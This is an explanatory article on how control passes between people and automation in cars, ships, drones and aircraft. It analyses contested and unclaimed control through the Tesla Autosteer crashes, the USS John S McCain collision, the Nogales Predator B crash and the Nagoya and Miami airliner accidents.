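# Who is in control? Preventing contested or unclaimed authority when people and automation hand over command

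## What does it mean to be in control, and how can a handoff go wrong?

Cars, aircraft, ships, drones and factory machines often take commands from both a person at the controls and an automatic system, and some also take them from a second person at a separate control station. Command passes between them, sometimes many times in a single trip and usually without trouble. A handoff goes wrong when two parties both act as if they were in command, or when neither does because each leaves the job to the other.

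The second failure can happen on an ordinary drive. A driver has switched on one system that keeps the car in its lane and another that keeps its speed. She tugs the wheel to get around a pothole, hard enough to switch off the lane-keeping, and then relaxes her grip, assuming the car is steering itself again. But the lane-keeping is still off, and because the speed control is still on, the car drifts out of its lane without slowing down.

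The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found this pattern when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which combines a steering function (Autosteer) with adaptive cruise control. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes from 2018 to August 2022 in which the driver appeared to have unknowingly switched off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on. A lighter review of the following year's crashes found 56 more. None of the 111 crashes was fatal. They make up about a quarter of the 467 crashes that NHTSA could classify as relevant, according to its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024). NHTSA inferred what the drivers believed from videos and data logs, and it blamed both inattention and the system's design. Some of these drivers may have had no particular belief about who was steering.

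### Terms

A *controller* is any party, human or automatic, that can send commands to the machine, such as the driver or Autosteer. A controller has *control authority* when the machine will carry out its commands, and the controller that has this authority at a given moment is the *holder*. A *handoff* moves control authority from one controller to another. In an *override*, a controller takes control without the holder's consent, as when a driver pulls the wheel against the lane-keeping system, or a car brakes by itself while the driver's foot is on the accelerator.

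Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, define a controller's authority over a single resource, such as a robot's navigation, relative to one other controller. This authority comes in grades. The weakest is access, which lets a controller use the resource but not take it from the other. Pre-emption lets it take the resource. The strongest grade, a control guarantee, prevents the other controller from taking the resource back. If both controllers have only access, each has to wait for the other to release the resource. If both have pre-emption, they can keep taking it from each other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais call inefficient or even dangerous.

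The right to start a handoff is separate from the right to steer. A lane-keeping system may have full authority over the steering but no authority to transfer it to the driver, so it can only request that the driver take over.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Authority is easily confused with ability, which is the capacity to perceive the situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out in the time available. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel of an ordinary car still has full authority over the steering but is unable to use it. An alert passenger with a driving licence may be able to drive the car but has no authority to do so.

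Responsibility is a separate concept that covers both the duty to do a job properly and accountability afterwards for how it went. Software cannot be held accountable for a crash, so its share of the responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it.

The three ought to fit together. Nobody should have authority over more than they can handle, and nobody should bear responsibility for more than they have authority over. For each controller, then:

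responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Partial driving automation makes this rule hard to follow, because drivers stay legally responsible while doing less and less of the driving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) starts from this tension. A driver may have the formal right to take the wheel but have been out of the task for too long to be able to drive when it matters. Designers also sometimes break the rule on purpose, for example by giving drivers the authority to cancel an automatic emergency manoeuvre in a situation that may be too fast for them to handle.

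Ability also changes during a trip, which is a large part of why handoffs are needed. Heavy rain can blind a camera and reduce the automation's ability to steer. Its authority should then pass to someone who can steer. The driver can take over if she is awake and watching the road. If she isn't, the automation cannot safely hand over to her, whatever her duties under the law or the manual.

### Sixteen states

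When a function such as steering can pass between two controllers, A and B, three facts matter: whose commands the machine obeys, whether A believes it has control, and whether B believes it does. The machine may obey A, B, both or neither, and each controller either believes it has control or doesn't, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. An automatic controller "believes" it has control when a stored value, such as a variable in its software, marks it as active.

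| The machine obeys | Only A believes it is the holder | Only B believes it is the holder | Both believe it | Neither believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **Sound** | Wrong belief: B's commands do nothing, and A's stray inputs count | Contested: B's commands do nothing | Unclaimed: A could act but does not |
| B | Wrong belief: A's commands do nothing, and B's stray inputs count | **Sound** | Contested: A's commands do nothing | Unclaimed: B could act but does not |
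| Both | Wrong belief: B's stray inputs also count | Wrong belief: A's stray inputs also count | Contested: the commands mix or alternate | Unclaimed: either could act, neither does |
| Neither | Wrong belief: A's commands do nothing | Wrong belief: B's commands do nothing | Contested: nobody's commands do anything | Unclaimed: nobody acts, and nobody could |

Two of the sixteen cases are sound. In those, the machine obeys exactly one controller, and both controllers know which one. The bottom right corner, where nobody is in charge, is harmless in a parked car but a failure in a moving machine unless something else intervenes.

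*Unclaimed control* means that no controller acts as holder, usually because each treats another as the holder. If A is the driver, the pothole example belongs in the top right cell. Nothing in the car is broken. It would respond to her steering, and the lane-keeping system has correctly registered that it is off, but she has not noticed that she has control of the steering.

*Contested control* means that two controllers act as if they are in charge of the same function at the same time. Tessier and Dehais produced it in a laboratory experiment in which a ground robot searched for targets and a remote operator took manual control to identify them. While the operator was busy with the video, the experimenters triggered a battery failure, and a safety procedure started to drive the robot back to base. On the screen, a battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked from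 "manual" to "supervised", and a "Back to base" label lit up. Eye-tracking confirmed that nine of the 13 operators missed all three changes. They kept trying to identify the target while the software tried to drive the robot back.

A second experiment, with 11 people, replaced the video picture with a message about the battery for four seconds. Nine gave control back at once. The other two understood the conflict but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out. This seems to me the more instructive result of the two, because a display cannot settle a disagreement about who should be in control, even though it can correct a false belief about who is.

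In each of the remaining six cells, exactly one controller believes it is the holder, but the machine's state does not match that belief. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described such a case in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). A crew member aboard the destroyer John S McCain unintentionally moved the steering to another console, the helmsman perceived a loss of steering, and ten sailors died in the collision that followed.

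The table also shows why the handoff is vulnerable. Moving from one sound cell to the other requires three changes: the machine must start obeying B, A must stop believing it is the holder, and B must start believing it is. If these happen one at a time, there are six possible orders, and each passes through two unsound cells. If A lets go first, control is unclaimed until B notices, and if B takes hold first, control is contested until A lets go. A designer can choose which unsound state the system passes through and how briefly, and can try to make the changes happen nearly together, but can't avoid unsound states entirely if the changes happen one at a time.

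A common reason handoffs get stuck halfway is that someone mistakes requesting a transfer of control for completing it. For example, a driver presses the button to turn on the automation and takes her hands off the wheel, even though the automation may be unable to take control at that moment.

### One question for each function

So far the table covers a single function, but most machines have several. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an airliner, where lateral navigation (where the aircraft points) and vertical navigation (how it climbs and descends) are handed over separately. Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take back either. For much of such a flight, pilots and automation each control part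 of the navigation.

The number of unsound states grows quickly as functions are added. With two functions and two controllers, there are 16 × 16 = 256 combined states, and only 4 are sound. Inagaki imagines an operator who asks, "Am I supposed to be responsible for this function, or is the automation?" The operator needs a separate, up-to-date answer for every function.

In the Autosteer crashes, the cruise control was still holding the speed, but nobody was steering. A complete shutdown would have been noticeable because the car would have begun to slow. With the cruise control still on, it probably still felt as if the car were driving itself. This kind of error is called *mode confusion*, a person's false belief about what the automation is doing or which functions it controls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, about two million vehicles, for a remedy meant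 partly to reduce mode confusion.

Drivers' mistaken beliefs about their own cars make the problem worse. Some lane-centring systems stay on while the driver makes small corrections, and others switch off. Most drivers believe theirs stays on, whether or not it does, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, a summary of an owner survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. Owners of systems that do stay on were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would go on driving hands-free where most people would feel uneasy. These are self-reports, and owners of different brands differ in other ways, but they are consistent with NHTSA's comparison of Autopilot with its competitors. Autosteer resisted the driver's hand and then switched off, and the agency thought this could discourage drivers from steering at all.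 The other systems it tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards.

### Trading and sharing

A person and a computer can divide one function in two basic ways. In *trading*, they take turns performing it. In *sharing*, they perform it together and the machine combines their inputs. Inagaki, who takes the distinction from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, counts power steering as sharing because the computer extends what the person can do. He also includes lane-keeping support that adds a little torque to the driver's own, and a driver who steers while the computer handles the speed. This last arrangement is better treated as two functions with one holder each, since the driver and the computer are not acting on the same function.

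The sixteen states describe traded control. When control is shared, designers want the state in which "the machine obeys both, and both believe it". Whether combining inputs is a good idea is a separate dispute.

George and colleagues built simple versions of traded and shared control for a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. In the traded version, a driver who turned the wheel with more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, a light touch, got complete authority over the steering. The automation began to regain authority only after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. In the shared version, both could apply torque to the wheel at once. The 24 participants overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h, and in every automated trial the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

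Drivers reacted sooner under shared control than under traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and had more time left before a collision. I would be cautious about the difference in reaction time, because the clock stopped at the onset of conflicting torques under shared control but at the change of authority under traded control. The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university's community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. Slower reactions went with higher ratings of having sufficient control, so a driver's sense of being in control may be a poor guide to how quickly she would step in.

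### How long there is to notice

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) covers 75 metres in three seconds. If it is 1.8 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, it has only 85 centimetres on either side. With its heading off by just two degrees, it moves sideways at about 87 centimetres per second and reaches the line in roughly one second. A driver who takes three seconds to work out that nobody is steering is by then well into the next lane or off the road.

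The crash data show the same timescale. Of the 55 crashes NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's own steering had switched Autosteer off.

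## What happened when crews lost track of which console had control?

A large ship turns slowly, so a crew that loses track of who is steering has minutes to find out, while a driver has seconds. On 21 August 2017, the crew of the John S McCain had three minutes and 19 seconds to find out before their destroyer and a tanker collided in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The steering gear worked the whole time, but it was taking commands from a console whose operator didn't know he had control of the steering.

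Eleven years earlier, near Nogales, Arizona, the pilot of a Predator B drone switched from a frozen console to a working one and unknowingly shut off the engine's fuel. He knew which console he had switched to, but he had overlooked the position of one of its levers.

### Two ways to move a destroyer's steering

The McCain's crew steered the ship and controlled its engines from touch screens, part of an Integrated Bridge and Navigation System that the Navy had installed a year earlier. Five stations could steer the ship, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. They included the helm, the lee helm beside it on the bridge, and aft steering, a backup station towards the stern.

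In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved from one station to another only after a sailor at each had pressed a button (a *two-party transfer*). In backup manual mode, the software automatically offered the steering to the other stations, and any of them could take it without the helm's agreement (a *unilateral transfer*). Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that backup mode worked this way so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could take over if an attack destroyed the bridge, without waiting for a confirmation that might never come.

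The captain used backup mode for another reason. He had come to distrust the system's automation in crowded waters after it raised alerts on 63 occasions that August, mostly about steering and mostly soon fixed. At about 04:36 he ordered the helm into backup. This gave him more direct control, but it also removed the requirement that two sailors complete a transfer of control, a safeguard that The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision* singles out. According to Miller and colleagues, the danger was not clear to the captain or even to the Navy.

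### From the order to the collision

At 05:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move control of the propellers (thrust) to the lee helm and leave steering where it was. The table tracks control of the rudder from that point. Its times come from Singapore's investigators and from Miller and colleagues, who differ by some seconds on the last few transfers. The final column is based partly on what sailors later told investigators and partly on inference from their actions.

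| Time | Event | Station the rudder obeyed | Who was thought to be steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:19 | The captain orders thrust to the lee helm | Helm | The helmsman, correctly |
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm by mistake | Lee helm | The helmsman, for a few seconds |
| About 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering | Lee helm | Nobody |
| About 05:22 | The captain orders 10 knots, and only the port propeller slows | Lee helm | Nobody |
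| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | Aft steering | Aft steering, correctly |
| About 05:23:15 | Control jumps back to the bridge | Helm | Probably aft steering |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | Aft steering | Aft steering, correctly |
| 05:23:58 | Collision | Aft steering | Aft steering, correctly |

Nobody has established which button press transferred control of the steering. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the sailor supervising them all denied touching anything that could have done it. The system's logs showed no malfunction, so the Navy concluded that somebody on watch must have made the transfer. The NTSB thought the most likely explanation was a unilateral transfer started from the lee helm, according to its findings, which PassageMaker reprints in full.

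According to the NTSB's report, as quoted in Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*, the steering mode changed from backup to computer-assisted at the same moment as the steering station changed. This may have made the mistake harder to undo. If the normal rules then applied, the helm could no longer take the steering back without the lee helm's agreement or the emergency override.

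The transfer also moved the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it one to four degrees to the right to keep the ship on course against the current. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the rudder went to the centre when steering passed to the lee helm, and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman turned his wheel, saw no response and called out a loss of steering.

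At first the helmsman wrongly believed he was steering, when the station next to him controlled the rudder. After he reported the loss of steering, control was unclaimed, because the lee helmsman could have steered at any moment but thought he had been given only the throttles. Aft steering took control 142 seconds after the transfer, and the ship had travelled roughly 1.3 kilometres since then. Both men's screens showed the name of the station in control, in a small box with green text only slightly larger than 12-point type.

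### A second fault that looked like the first

The drift to the left was slow. What turned it into a swing across the tanker's path was a separate mistake with the throttles.

The McCain had two propeller shafts, and while the helm controlled both, the throttles were *ganged*, meaning that moving one moved the other. Transferring thrust took two steps, one for each shaft, and separated the throttles. The supervising sailor transferred the port shaft first, but the shout about steering interrupted him, and somebody transferred the starboard shaft later. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to link the throttles again, but the investigators found that the shafts kept running independently.

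When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. Professional Mariner gives the commanded speeds as 44 revolutions per minute for the port shaft and 87 for the starboard. According to the Navy, the starboard shaft kept turning at its old speed for another 68 seconds, which pushed the bow to the left. Singapore's investigators found that the rate of turn rose from about 0.2 degrees per second at 05:22 to 0.5 shortly after 05:23.

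The captain could not understand why the ship was turning when an indicator showed the rudder at zero. He and his second in command kept looking for a fault in the steering, which had given so much trouble before. The problem was partly in the steering, because nobody was steering. But even if the crew had located steering control at that point, they would still have had to discover that the throttles were unequal.

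While trying to recover the steering, the crew briefly fought over it. The helm and aft steering each had a large red override button that seized control for its own station, but many of the crew believed that the button on the bridge sent control aft. At 05:23:01 a sailor at aft steering pressed the button there and took control. Seconds later, according to Miller and colleagues, a sailor on the bridge pressed the other button, meaning to help, and took control away from aft steering. Tessier and Dehais warn about this kind of mutual pre-emption, though in this case both sailors wanted aft steering to have control.

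During these exchanges the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left, towards the tanker. Singapore's investigators attributed this to a steering test at the aft station, where the crew changed modes before returning the rudder to the centre. Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History* says instead that the aft console was already set to 33 degrees left when it took control, and that its helmsman didn't know. The Diplomat (2017) adds that sailors are supposed to match their console to the ordered rudder angle, and that they had not done so. The NTSB calls the movement inadvertent, which fits either account. Matching the consoles before transferring control would prevent a swing caused by an old setting but not one caused by a badly timed test, so the choice of remedy depends on which account is correct.

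The crew then put the rudder to the right, and the ship had nearly stopped swinging when the tanker's bow hit it.

### The override button

The NTSB found that if the crew had pressed the override button on the bridge when the helmsman first lost steering, they would have regained it and probably avoided the collision.

Accounts differ on whether anyone on the bridge pressed the button. Professional Mariner reports that nobody did. Miller and colleagues report the late, mistaken press described above, and Singapore's investigators also say the helm regained control at about 05:23:15. In either account, nobody pressed the button during the first two minutes, when it could have helped most.

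The finding complicates the case against unilateral transfer. A unilateral transfer most likely caused the confusion, but another one, made deliberately from the helm, was also the quickest way to end it. The helmsman could not have relied on the lee helmsman to agree to give back control he didn't know he had. If every transfer required both sides to agree, a crew would be stuck whenever the person in control was unaware of having it, disabled or dead.

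In its first recommendation, the NTSB asked the Navy to run these destroyers in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. This keeps two-party transfer for routine changes, when there is time to ask, and unilateral takeover for situations that need it. A separate override button suits this arrangement better than a mode that lets any station take over with its ordinary controls, but the crew has to know what the button does, and many of the McCain's crew did not.

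Two-party transfer is also less reliable when the two consoles stand side by side, because one person can make both of the required presses. On the McCain, the lee helmsman told investigators that he had leaned over to the helmsman's screen and completed the thrust transfer himself. A sailor in a hurry might confirm both sides of a steering transfer in the same way.

### Blame and repairs

NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It lists backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The design of the touch screens is not part of the probable cause, but one of the 27 findings is that it made the crew's errors more likely.

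The problems went beyond the screens. The bridge's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before, and the chief petty officer responsible for training him had received at most an hour of instruction on the system. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a different console and said he had not slept the night before. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous 24 hours. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the Navy's technical manual did not mention the control for ganging the throttles and only partly explained how to split steering and thrust in backup mode.

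In its own report of October 2017, the Navy gave three causes: loss of awareness after mistakes with the controls, failure to follow the rules of navigation, and watchstanders who did not know the system well enough. It did not list the design as a cause. In a separate statement, the Navy said that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency. The captain and the chief petty officer later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

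The Navy's response suggests that it also saw a problem in the equipment. In instructions to every destroyer, it warned that the choice of stations created the "potential for inadvertent transfer of control or loss of awareness of control location". It required captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, which is what the McCain's captain had been trying to do. In autumn 2018 the Navy also began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. A year later it was planning to fit new destroyers with physical throttles and simpler touch screens, and to refit 32 existing ships over seven years.

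Physical throttles would let a lee helmsman see and feel that one lever was ahead of the other, but they would not by themselves show which console controlled the steering. The NTSB also asked for written procedures for transferring control between all the bridge stations, manuals that covered ganging, and training in which sailors had to demonstrate a transfer. It wanted the Navy to follow an established design standard when modernising such systems and to adopt the rest rules that apply to merchant crews.

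Crews on other Navy ships have made related mistakes. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes four steering scares that turned out not to be hardware failures. On one ship, control was still at aft steering after the previous day's checks. The bridge reported a loss of steering, and the aft helmsman tried to take control but unknowingly sent it back to the bridge. Finding the error took up to 20 minutes. On another ship, a mariner mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control from the bridge without permission while a second ship was alongside. On a third, new helmsmen took over and assumed the autopilot was on, but the ship was in hand steering and wandered about 40 degrees off course towards a tug and its tow.

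These cases make it harder to blame the confusion aboard the McCain on one tired crew. However, the Navy uses more than 20 different control consoles, so the cases don't test the McCain's screens.

### The lever with two jobs

A Predator B crashed near Nogales on 25 April 2006 while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. Its pilot, an employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat on the ground at one of two nearly identical consoles. A Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

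Each console had a "condition lever", and its function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) sets out the three positions:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera operator's console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
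| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Closes the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle, which was correct for the camera but commanded a shutdown when the console was controlling an aircraft in flight.

During the flight the pilot's console locked up. It was still in control, but the pilot could not rely on it, so he decided to switch to the camera operator's console. The lockup checklist required him to match that console's controls to his own first, which meant pushing its condition lever forward. The checklist was within reach, but he did not consult it. When control switched, the lever was in the middle position, which closed the fuel valve.

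A handoff can transfer authority correctly and still fail, because the machine starts to follow whatever settings the new console has. In terms of the sixteen states, this handoff looks sound. One person had moved himself and control of the aircraft from one console to another, with no rival controller and no doubt about where control was meant to be.

The pilot soon became less sure of what he controlled. He could see that the drone was losing height but not why. The camera operator's main display did not usually show engine data, and the warnings on a lower screen competed with many others. The same tone sounded for every fault. With the engine stopped, the aircraft switched to battery power and shut down equipment to save electricity, including its satellite link and the transponder that let air traffic controllers follow it. The display probably went blank, and the pilot found it hard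 to tell that his second console had not frozen as well. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

Instead, he sent the drone into its lost-link routine, which automatically flies a planned route when the radio connection fails. The automation could follow the route but not reopen the fuel valve or restart the engine. The drone sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, left its protected airspace and crashed within 100 yards of a house, without hurting anyone.

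### Causes and recommendations at Nogales

The NTSB found two probable causes. The pilot failed to use the checklist, and no flight instructor was in the control station, though the agency's approval for this pilot required one to be there. NTSB's *Unmanned Aircraft Crash Near Nogales International Airport* (2007) also lists the repeated lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance and the agency's weak supervision of the programme as contributing factors.

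The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. After the lockup, he first phoned the instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. The flight manual called for a technician to take the camera operator's seat and help with the checklist, but the pilot didn't ask the technician who was there.

The logbook recorded nine lockups in three months, including two before takeoff on the day of the accident. Staff usually cleared them by switching the power off and on. After the last one, they had swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles, which may only have moved the fault to the backup.

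Of the NTSB's 22 recommendations, 17 went to Customs and Border Protection and five to the Federal Aviation Administration. In the first, the NTSB asked for changes to the aircraft system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. It also called for distinct warnings ranked by urgency, a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight radio link, a fix for the lockups, training in emergency procedures and a backup pilot within reach. Another design change, proposed after the accident, would block a transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles did not match. In October 2007 the NTSB still could not judge whether it worked, because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details.

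### Matching the settings

A console that takes over brings its settings with it. If the machine is acting on one value and the new console holds another, the machine jumps by the difference at the moment of transfer:

jump = setting on the receiving console − setting in force

On the McCain, the rudder was about three degrees right and the lee helm was set to zero, so the rudder moved about three degrees left when the lee helm took control. If Naval Safety Command is right about the aft console, the rudder made a far larger jump two and a half minutes later. At Nogales, the fuel was on, but the lever on the console taking control was set to "fuel off".

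Operators can follow a checklist to remove the difference by hand. A checklist takes very little to introduce, but it depends on somebody remembering it during an emergency, when people switch consoles in a hurry. The block proposed for the Predator would check automatically. To be useful in a lockup, it should compare the receiving lever with the actual position of the fuel valve, since the frozen console's reading may be out of date. It should also show the pilot which lever is wrong, because a silent refusal would look like a second lockup.

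The machine could also keep its current setting until the new operator deliberately changes it. The fuel valve would then have stayed open whatever the position of the lever. For a while, the lever would not show the true state of the engine, so the display would have to. Giving the fuel and the camera separate controls would prevent this particular problem without any of these mechanisms.

Two-party transfer would not replace these measures, and none of them would replace it. At Nogales, a second confirmation would have achieved little, because the pilot wanted the transfer and would have confirmed it at both consoles, if the frozen one could still respond. On the McCain, a strict matching rule might have blocked the first transfer by luck, because the two stations differed by three degrees. A rule with a small tolerance would have allowed it, and the lee helmsman still would not have known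 that he was steering.

Matching also doesn't prevent problems caused by broken parts. In August 2023, the crew of the cargo ship BBC Africa moved the steering from one side of the bridge to the centre helm in the Houston Ship Channel, and the rudder swung hard to port against the helmsman's actions. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025) reports that a failed component caused the swing, although it looks like a mismatch. The crew had found no fault in their tests before departure.

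### How far was the design to blame?

In both accidents the people at the controls were poorly prepared for the task, and on the McCain they were also exhausted. A well-rested crew that had practised the transfer might have noticed the green text or pressed the right button. The McCain's type of navigation system had been in service on destroyers for years without a major accident, which supports the Navy's emphasis on training. But a design that lets an ordinary slip cause a major accident can also go years without one if the slip usually happens in open water.

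The NTSB's 27 findings support the view that the screens and the backup mode made the error easier, but they don't show how much of the risk would have remained after better training. Knowing how often trained and rested crews lose track of control on this console, compared with a different one, would help settle the matter, but the findings don't include that figure.

The evidence against the Predator's console is stronger. In July 2004, 21 months before Nogales, a US Coast Guard crew switched operating positions on a very similar General Atomics drone. The fuel cut off in the same way, but the crew restarted the engine. Crews from two organisations stopped an engine in flight by switching positions, and a checklist was still the main protection against this at the time of the Nogales flight.

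## How do pilots and autopilots end up fighting each other, or both letting go?

Airline pilots can switch off an autopilot with a button, but a pilot in a hurry may push or pull on the controls instead, so the aircraft's designers have to decide how the autopilot should respond. At Nagoya in 1994, a co-pilot pushed hard for half a minute and the autopilot stayed on. Near Miami in 1972, a light push may have switched off part of an autopilot without anyone noticing.

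### Nagoya, 1994

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was less than two minutes from landing at Nagoya on the evening of 26 April 1994, with the co-pilot flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the "go lever", which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb away (a *go-around*). The go lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when they grip the thrust lever.

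The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain saw what had happened and told the co-pilot to "disengage it", then to push the nose down. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of them switched on both autopilots. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, could not establish who. The crew may have wanted the autopilots' landing mode to return the aircraft to the descent path. But go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

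An A300 raises and lowers its nose with two sets of surfaces. The elevators are hinged to the back of a larger surface, the horizontal stabiliser, which can also tilt. Tilting the stabiliser is called *trimming*, and it normally spares the pilot from holding a steady force on the controls. In go-around and landing modes, pushing on the control column could overpower the autopilot's commands to the elevators but did not cancel its commands to the stabiliser. As the co-pilot held the elevators down, the autopilot kept tilting the stabiliser the other way to return to the climb it was set to fly.

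| Local time | Event | Elevators | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 20:14:05 | Normal descent | 0–1° nose-down | 5.3° nose-up |
| 20:14:18 | Both autopilots engage | 3.5° nose-down | 5.3° nose-up |
| About 20:14:37 | The stabiliser nears its limit | 8.5° nose-down | 12.3° nose-up |
| 20:14:57 | Thrust starts rising to maximum | 9.9° nose-down | 12.3° nose-up |

At first the two movements cancelled out. But the stabiliser and its elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so each degree of stabiliser tilt has a much larger effect, and the nose began to rise. The cockpit recorder picked up three sounds that were probably the co-pilot using his trim switch, which did nothing while an autopilot was on.

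The co-pilot controlled the elevators while the autopilot controlled the stabiliser, so each surface had only one controller, but the two still worked against each other over the aircraft's pitch. A designer who wants one holder per function therefore has to define functions by their effect on the aircraft rather than by control surface.

At 20:14:49 the co-pilot switched both autopilots off. This settled who was in control but did not move the stabiliser. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Like the pilot at Nogales, he had taken over a machine with a setting he didn't know about. Eight seconds after he switched the autopilots off, an automatic protection against stalling applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up further.

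The captain took the controls at 20:15:03, pushed the column fully forward and asked, "What's the matter with this?" He then abandoned the landing and added thrust himself. The nose rose to 52 degrees, the wings stalled, and the aircraft hit the ground 100 seconds after the co-pilot touched the lever. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

### Why the crew kept pushing

The captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode and told the co-pilot so twice while the autopilots were on, but the crew had trouble getting out of it. Pressing the button for landing mode was not enough, because they first had to select a different mode for both the lateral and the vertical path. The commission concluded that they did not understand the system well enough to do this.

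It considered three reasons why the captain kept ordering the co-pilot to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, he may have thought that the co-pilot had already cancelled go-around mode, or he may have believed, from his experience on Boeing 747s, that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot. The A300 gave some support to that last belief. A pilot was allowed to press on the controls to help the autopilot while it was capturing the approach path, but doing the same in go-around mode was dangerous.

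The flight manual included a caution about pushing against the autopilot in go-around mode, but the commission found the manual hard for pilots to understand. It also found that the aircraft did not properly alert them when the stabiliser moved. According to a summary in the trade magazine FlightGlobal, the commission's final report faulted the design of the flight-control computers as well as the crew and their training.

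Operators had already reported three similar incidents to Airbus by 1991, and in 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled hard enough in go-around mode. China Airlines had planned to modify this aircraft but hadn't yet done so. After the crash, the French aviation authority made the modification mandatory.

With the modification, a hard push overrides the autopilot, which is probably what the pilot intends. If the co-pilot had pushed hard enough at the start to trigger the override, the stabiliser would have stayed close to its normal position. The drawback is that a pilot can also override the autopilot by accident.

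### Miami, 1972

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, was approaching Miami late on 29 December 1972 when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. Both of its bulbs had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to switch on the autopilot. They then turned their attention to the light. Six minutes later the aircraft flew into the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

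In its full "command" mode, the L-1011's autopilot flew the heading or vertical path the crew had selected. In its basic mode, *control wheel steering*, it held the aircraft's attitude, which a pilot could change with a light force on the wheel. A separate function, altitude hold, could run in either mode. If a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with 15 pounds of force (about 67 newtons), altitude hold disengaged and the autopilot went back to holding the nose at a fixed angle.

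The lever that engaged the autopilot did not move when this happened, and no disconnect warning came on. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the normal signs were that one light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two panels, so a pilot would have had to notice their absence.

The flight recorder shows a slight downward jolt 288 seconds before the crash, as the captain was telling the second officer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB thought it conceivable that the captain had pressed on the control wheel as he turned to speak, releasing altitude hold, but it could not prove this. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and 30 seconds passed before anyone corrected it. At about the same time, the first officer set a new heading on the autopilot's control panel, so he had reason to check which autopilot modes were engaged.

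The fatal descent began two minutes later, when one or both pilots reduced power. The NTSB believed they did so deliberately because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. Altitude hold would have adjusted the nose to keep the aircraft at 2,000 feet, but it was off, so the aircraft descended when power was reduced. Slight nose-down movements of the controls added to the descent.

A half-second chime sounded at 1,750 feet, 94 seconds before impact, but nobody mentioned it. An air traffic controller later saw 900 feet on his radar display and asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" He didn't mention the altitude because his display sometimes showed wrong values for up to three sweeps, and the crew's calm reply reassured him. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

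Neither the pilots nor the autopilot was controlling the altitude, although the autopilot was still steering the heading and keeping the nose steady. The flight felt normal to the passengers who survived. Tesla drivers encountered the same pattern when Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on.

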